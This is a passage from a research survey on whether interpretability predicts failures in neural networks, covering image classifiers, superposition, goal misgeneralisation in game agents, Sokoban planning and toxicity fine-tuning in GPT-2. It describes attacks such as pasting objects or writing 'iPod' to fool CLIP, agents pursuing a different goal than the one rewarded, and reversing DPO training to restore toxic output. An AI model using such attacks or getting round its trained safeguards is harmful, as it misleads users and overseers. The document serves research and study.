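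*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much sharper reversals. In one test, the prompt contained simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem that broke the pattern, such as 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B was 81% accurate after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% accurate after 2.19 trillion and 82% accurate after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy swung similarly when the examples in the prompt labelled positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. Scores on standard tests stayed stable throughout, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the losses.

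These failures don't show that induction heads had disappeared. In some of the tests, models fail by continuing or repeating a pattern too readily, and Wen and colleagues suggest that induction heads may cause some of the blind repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traced the strongest induction heads in 3-billion-parameter models back through training. In a model that grew by copying its own layers, most of these strongest heads came from heads that had formed early.

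The accounts based on small networks don't predict such reversals. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows only one switch, from generalising to memorising, and the mixed method in the two-layer network replaced in-context learning only once. But the lack of a steady decline doesn't refute these accounts, because the 2023 experiments and the formula both imply that varied data can delay fading for a very long time.

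Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data determines which kind dominates. They haven't identified the circuits, but they tested the role of the data. They continued training a partly trained OLMo3-32B on text from the original run that had seemed to favour either real arithmetic or pattern-matching. Each selection made the model behave more consistently in the intended way, while with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two. They call this experiment preliminary, and it covered only the arithmetic test.

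## Image classifiers: what single neurons reveal about mistakes

Researchers have predicted mistakes in image classifiers from what a single neuron or a small group of neurons responds to, without tracing a whole circuit. For example, if neurons that support the label "great white shark" also respond to baseballs, then pasting a baseball next to a whale might make the network classify the whale as a shark. Such predictions require an accurate description of what the neurons respond to, and researchers still disagree about how many neurons have such a description.

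### Describing a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the network on a large set of photographs and see which ones activate the neuron most. This can mislead, because a neuron whose top photographs all show cars might be responding to wheels, roads or shiny metal. Feature visualisation helps to separate these possibilities. A program starts with random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's output as high as possible, so whatever appears in the final image should be something that raises that output.

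A neuron's incoming weights show which earlier neurons it depends on, and where in the image. Olah and colleagues used them to explain a car detector in InceptionV1. Its weights from a window detector are positive in the upper part of its input area and negative in the lower part, while its weights from a wheel detector have the opposite pattern. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to windows above wheels. It should respond poorly to a car lying on its roof, which nobody could learn from ordinary car photographs.

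### Pasting in an object to change the label

Neurons rarely act alone, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped their common combinations. The researchers ran InceptionV1 on a million training images, recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each, and arranged the recordings so that similar ones were close together. For each small area of this map, they averaged the activity, synthesised an image to match it, and estimated how much the averaged activity raised or lowered each label's logit.

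They then looked for combinations that favoured one label over another. One that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, it changed to "baseball". The network also seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank with features it used for steam locomotives.

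For each pair of labels, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches produced the intended label in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the researchers chose the most effective size and corner. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't working just by covering up the original object.

These predictions came from the network's internals, since the researchers used the map to work out both what to add and which label would result. But they had picked pairs of labels for which the map showed something promising, and they say that not every pair has this. They also tested only one network. Patches that a program optimises to fool a network work much more reliably, though they don't come from a person's understanding of the network.

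In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas. They used images whose regions people had labelled by content, and searched for the formula that best matched the regions that excited each neuron. In a network that classifies scenes, a neuron that supported the label "swimming hole" fitted the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Making the water blue changed the label to "grotto", and the same edit fooled other networks. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room", but the edit did not have this effect on the other networks.

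These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. The igloo example is a stronger reason to look inside a network than the blue water one. The mistake about blue water probably comes from the training photographs, so someone could find it by studying them, but it would be hard to guess that one particular network confuses igloos with clean rooms.

### When writing overrides the object

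*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with text from the internet. Some of its neurons respond to an idea in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The researchers sampled 50 neurons from a late layer and could interpret 76% of them. Another 18% responded to several distinct things, and 6% remained unexplained. Because the sample was small, the interpretable share of the whole layer might be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

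If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing that name on something else could change how the model labels it. When "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's research summary, *multimodal neurons*, reports that photographs of handwritten words also often fooled CLIP. It describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers used the string to activate this neuron and make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The meerkat and the dog are again hand-picked examples.

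The paper's credits show that the general weakness was found without studying individual neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have tried writing a false label. The finance neuron suggested a less obvious attack, which was to write "$$$" to make CLIP classify an image as a piggy bank, even though that text doesn't name the object.

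Single neurons also do not account for everything a network can recognise. CLIP can often identify photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and could not break this ability down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city".

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, are hard to describe because they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who saw only the car photographs that activate it would not know it also responds to cats, and could miss a possible source of mistakes.

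Superposition would explain why such neurons exist, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the independent directions in which its activity can vary. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature by both neurons rising together and another by one rising while the other falls. Each neuron responds to both features, but this is not superposition because the layer has two dimensions for its two features.

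In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when this would pay off. It has to squeeze a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

output = pos(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each column of W is an arrow that represents one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, with a higher penalty for errors on more important features.

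With five features and two dimensions, what the model stored depended on how often the features were present. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

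A simplified pentagon shows the cost. Give every arrow a length of 1 and set every constant in b to −0.31. For features that are either fully present or absent, the outputs are:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

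In the last row, the model's output omits both features that are present and includes one that isn't, because the arrow for feature 2 lies halfway between the other two. If each feature independently appears in 10% of inputs, only about 8% of inputs contain two or more, so the model can make such errors and still have a low training loss.

An attacker needn't wait for an unlucky combination. Without superposition, only a change in feature 1 affects its reading. In the pentagon, changes in all five do. For a small change of fixed total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the attacker can move the reading further (before the cut-off at zero) by a factor of

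√(1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 1.58

The factor grows with the number of features per dimension. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to this vulnerability in real networks, where other explanations also work.

Two papers from 2025 further tested the link between superposition and adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily attacks worked, and training against attacks changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they tested only whether training against attacks changed superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson and colleagues,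 reports that in artificial settings, attack patterns can be predicted from how features are arranged, and that similar effects appear in an image transformer trained on small photographs. This is closer to a prediction from mechanism, but it requires knowing how the features are arranged, which is hard to determine in a large network.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Superposition is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders instead of reading neurons directly, and one reason they train networks with few weights. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence as one of Olah's co-authors, and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

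Under the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！*, a Chinese news report on the essay, foxes' pointed faces and jets of water also excite it, while round shapes suppress it. Olah and colleagues had also reported that InceptionV1 spread a car feature across dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical things facing the camera. The synthesised images had looked like dogs because the training set contains so many dogs.

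These descriptions imply different mistakes. A neuron for cats and cars should respond to a cat from any angle, whereas a V detector should respond to a folded collar and ignore a cat whose face looks round. Testing the neuron on such pictures would also guard against reading a broad label like "V shape" into a set of photographs after the fact, which is easy to do.

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, without changing its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive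 and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these had one main function, 7% had two related functions and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

Leiphone describes a more direct test, in which Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable, though each detected something broader, and one detected the curves that ten neurons had detected before. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to superposition, where neurons combine unrelated features. But the toy model predicts superposition only for features that are usually absent, and curves are common in photographs, so the result may not contradict the model.

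Other researchers were cautious. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton, of ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

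Both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running sum that connects a transformer's layers, but not in its MLP neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). Linsefors argues that the running sum needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The toy model's short list h has no cut-off at zero, so it resembles the running sum more than a layer of neurons. Readable neurons would therefore not rule out superposition elsewhere in the same model.

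### Predicting when a neuron fires

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, came out in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many experts, which are groups of neurons. Cammarata is one of the five authors, all of whom work at Goodfire.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

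- A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's output token by token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

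The first test is fairly easy, because a passage about inequality differs from random text in many ways. The second is harder, because the model benefits only if the output has the right timing and strength. It covers only strong activity, but Tigges and colleagues argue that this is what matters most. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activity on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

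inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the share of neurons kept under the same rule rises from about 8% to 18%. Inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read them all to explain one token.

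Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the results came from, and suggests trying gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to break the model's safety training. testingthewaters also proposes a useful baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

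### From a neuron's activity to a network's mistake

Tigges and colleagues' three tests don't show whether the model will give a wrong answer. To predict that, a researcher also needs to know how the neuron affects the output and how strong the competing evidence is. Suppose an image classifier's logit for "whale" is 3 higher than its logit for "shark", and a neuron that responds to baseballs adds 0.5 more to "shark" than to "whale" for each unit of its output. A baseball that raises the neuron's output by 4 narrows the gap to 1, so the label stays "whale". If no other neuron responded to the ball, the output would have to rise by more than 6 to change the label. Carter and colleagues' patches worked as often as they did partly because the map included each combination's estimated effect on the labels.

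Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Goodfire's view of neurons and comes from researchers at another company, Anthropic. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so understanding one neuron will seldom be enough to predict such an error.

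In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to look for problems more directly. Neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they add generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

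## Game-playing agents: which goal or plan survives in a new level

In an unfamiliar level, a game-playing agent (a network that chooses a series of moves) may get stuck, or it may play skilfully but head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

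Game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The network tries moves and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training adjusts its weights so that it gets more reward. The agents in CoinRun, the maze and Sokoban each have two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible move, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. The critic helps train the actor but doesn't choose the moves.

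### Detectors for coins and hazards

CoinRun is a video game in which a small figure runs and jumps through a level, dodging enemies and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and a program generates the layout of each level at random. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a convolutional network on this game for about 2 billion time steps in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The network takes one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time as input and has no memory of earlier images.

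To find out which objects the critic's estimate depended on, the researchers scaled the activity of one hidden layer up from zero to its actual level and added up how much each part of the layer changed the estimate along the way. A program then grouped channels that tended to contribute together (a channel is a grid holding one detector's output at every position in the image). The researchers labelled each group by looking at the pieces of image that activated it most. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among other things. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

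The agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. In another, the platform where it was about to land dropped out of view. Hilton and colleagues attributed many of the failures to the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky random choice of moves.

They also found that the network sometimes mistook one object for another. It mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, which raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. It once mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%. Each mistake lasted a single time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour, so these mistakes explain errors in the critic's estimate but not why the agent lost levels.

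To test the detectors, the researchers blinded the agent to one hazard at a time. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the detector's signal, which was nearly the same as setting all the weights from one channel to zero. Each version then played 10,000 levels:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blinded to buzzsaws | Blinded to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
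| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Failures due to buzzsaws rose about 34-fold in the first edited agent, while its other failures hardly changed. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These specific predictions came true, though the researchers created the failures themselves. The first edited agent was also only partly blind to buzzsaws. It must have had some other way of detecting them, because it lost fewer levels to them than the original agent did when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible (32.2%).

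### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues could read the detectors in only one of the five convolutional layers, and only when the network had trained on many game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. Consistent with this, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the readable layer was the one that located objects.

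Their reasoning is that a network with few levels can memorise them, whereas a network with many has to detect things that recur. A network trained on just 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers then trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels, and two of them judged how many of each network's features made sense. The figures below are averages:

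| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so readability rose with performance on new levels, not familiar ones. But the judgements were very subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher found 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

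One of the researchers' experiments complicates the idea that more varied training data makes a network's features readable. Feature visualisation produces recognisable images for neurons in photograph classifiers, but for CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour, even after the researchers added noise and more varied artwork to the game. They suspect that simple visual shortcuts were still enough to win. If so, variety makes features readable only when the task requires the network to handle that variety.

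### What happens when the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on generated levels where the coin was always at the far end, and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A success rate can hide which goal an agent learned, because an agent often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so its small advantage could come from getting stuck less often and avoiding hazards.

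The network that Hilton and colleagues had analysed has the same fault, but their analysis did not reveal it. They found a coin detector that raised the critic's estimate, so a reader could easily have concluded that the agent was aiming for the coin.

Hilton and colleagues did give a clue in the article when they noted that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods give the same total on every training level, but different totals when the coin and the wall are apart. The researchers mentioned this to explain why some objects affected the estimate in an unexpected direction, and did not make a prediction from it.

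Langosco and colleagues later compared their own critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This comparison could have exposed the problem before anyone watched the agent play, but only to someone who had already thought of separating the coin from the end of the level. That person could have found the problem more simply by moving the coin and watching the agent play.

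Even a correct reading of the critic would have led to a partly wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, which suggests that the agent would stop there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

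The coin's position had been constant in training, and placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. When only the layouts varied, the agent had developed a readable coin detector but had not learned to go to the coin.

Cues other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, they trained an agent where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting ones it didn't need.

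### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

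To find out what decides this, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Three distances helped to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the separation point to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the separation point to the cheese

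The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three factors was larger. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The effect of straight-line distance from the separation point is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The researchers are less sure that this distance influences the choice.

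None of this required looking inside the network. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post about the same project, reports that the researchers first noticed such patterns by watching videos of the mouse. They initially thought the separation point's distance from the corner also mattered, but when they tested it, it predicted the outcome no better than always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese.

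Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers each. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the cheese's position. To test these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the separation point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also something else.

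Mini and colleagues could then redirect the mouse by raising one of the layer's 32,768 values. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited value and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target. Across all targets in 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

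The researchers also recorded how the layer's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the layer's activity made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect, so they could weaken the goal this way but not strengthen it.

These experiments show how the network represents the cheese, but not why the mouse goes to the corner instead. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the second question. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was much more active when the route led up.

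When the cheese was in its usual region, a high total in this channel almost always meant that up was the right way to go. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but the cheese was usually in another direction. The channel therefore seemed to indicate the direction of the corner.

This led to the prediction that silencing the channel should help when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, because the mouse seldom needs to go up to reach it. In 1,000 such mazes, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time normally and 52% with the channel silenced. This is a good prediction from mechanism because it identified a component that does harm under particular conditions. But the mazes were chosen to suit the prediction, and silencing the channel would probably hurt wherever the mouse needs to go up. In 42% of the mazes, the mouse failed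 both with and without the channel. Several other channels signal directions in a similar way.

### How a network stores a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied recurrent networks of the same design, which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer carries forward 32 channels, each a grid of values laid out over the board. The networks learned only from rewards and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

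*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to look for a plan. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better with the network's internal activity than with the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

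To check whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way to the goal. They added the patterns found by the probes to the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and the long way as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long way in at most 34%.

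Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how the network builds such a plan. They found that they could read it without probes, because 59 of the 96 channels directly represent future movements. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box reaching that square will be pushed right. The plan develops in four steps:

1. The network marks likely movements next to the boxes and targets.
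2. Small grids of weights copy each mark to the next square. Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
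4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Separate channels hold plans for the distant future. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second push until the first is done.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by wiping what the channels carried over from the previous step. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. Four networks trained from other seeds had similar path channels and extension weights.

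### More thinking time, dead ends and longer routes

If a plan grows square by square, the network should benefit from extra time before it moves. Researchers had known since 2019 that showing the network the opening position ten times raised its success rate by 4.7%, so the mechanism explains this result but didn't predict it. Bush and colleagues added evidence that the agent uses extra time to plan. When they made it wait for five steps, the routes that the probes read from its activity became steadily more accurate. In versions of the network saved during early training, the better the probes could read a plan, the more additional levels the agent solved when it had to wait.

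Taufeeque and colleagues then tested the account of dead ends more directly. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target ran into a wall, and negative values travelled back along it until a different route took over. When they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network no longer abandoned the path, and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant plans, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold immediate plans, where negative values also have other uses.

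The mechanism also implies that the network settles on whichever route connects first, rather than comparing the lengths of complete routes. This is usually the shortest route because every route grows at about the same speed. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that the network should choose a longer route if that route had a head start. They set the network's internal state so that it began with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each 2 squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, even though training had penalised every extra step. When they left 3 squares unfinished on the long route instead of 2, the network chose the short one.

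This prediction was specific and not obvious, and changing a single square reversed the result. But it concerns one level and an internal state the researchers set by hand. They did not show that the network takes needlessly long routes in ordinary play.

### Why plans fade on larger boards

The networks trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues had shown earlier that their network could solve some much larger levels but failed on others that looked simple. It solved a zigzag level up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger version. It also solved a level with a dead end at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

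The network failed on larger boards because the values in its path channels weakened as a path grew. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the weights only strong enough for small boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve the zigzag level up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 × 40.

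A simple calculation shows why the size of this factor matters. Suppose each square passes 80% of its value to the next:

| Weights multiplied by | Share passed on | Left after 10 squares | Left after 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| 1.4 | 112% | 311% | 965% |

The real network limits how large its values can get, but too much amplification still caused problems. At a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer abandon wrong paths, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. However, the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, while its detailed results give 1.2. Even with stronger weights, plans faded again on much larger boards.

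Ordinary testing found this failure first, so it was not predicted from the mechanism, but knowing the mechanism let the researchers repair it without further training. The tests on large boards also used a modified network. The original's final component accepts only one board size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicted the next move with 77.9% accuracy.

Much of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

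## Trained-in good conduct in small language models: how it is held and how it gives way

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on huge amounts of text gives the model most of its abilities, including unwanted ones such as writing insults. Fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, then teaches it how to behave. Good conduct would be hard to lose by accident if fine-tuning removed the unwanted abilities, but a small later change might bring them back if fine-tuning only stops the model from using them. Researchers cannot tell which is true from a model's good behaviour alone, so they have examined its internal workings.

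### Steering around toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output patterns most resembled the direction the probe used. Many of these neurons raise the logits of swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, subtracting a single neuron's pattern from the running sum in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

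The researchers then fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one not:

loss = −log σ(β × (log P − log N))

P is the probability the fine-tuned model gives the preferred text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and N is the same ratio for the other text. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising P and lowering N. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208, and the model was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

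Fine-tuning had barely changed the toxic neurons or any other part of the model, but the toxic neurons now fired less strongly. They fire when the running sum points in certain directions, and fine-tuning had shifted the sum away from those directions. The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a number slightly below zero, so a change to its pattern still reaches the running sum, but with the sign reversed. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each output −0.05, and training changes each one's pattern by −0.01 in the same direction. These changes add up to a shift of 1,000 × (−0.05) × (−0.01) = 0.5 in that direction.

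This mechanism implies that the good conduct is fragile, because the model can still write toxic text and only a modest shift keeps it from doing so. Lee and colleagues confirmed that they could undo the training, raising toxicity back up to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it doesn't show how often ordinary further training would have the same effect, because they reversed the training deliberately, using what they knew about the neurons.

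### A thin layer over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, did test further training, on networks whose abilities they had chosen themselves. In one experiment, they pretrained small transformers to count how often a letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a network could get the answer by counting a and adding 1:

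| String | Count of a, plus 1 | Count of b |
|---|---|---|
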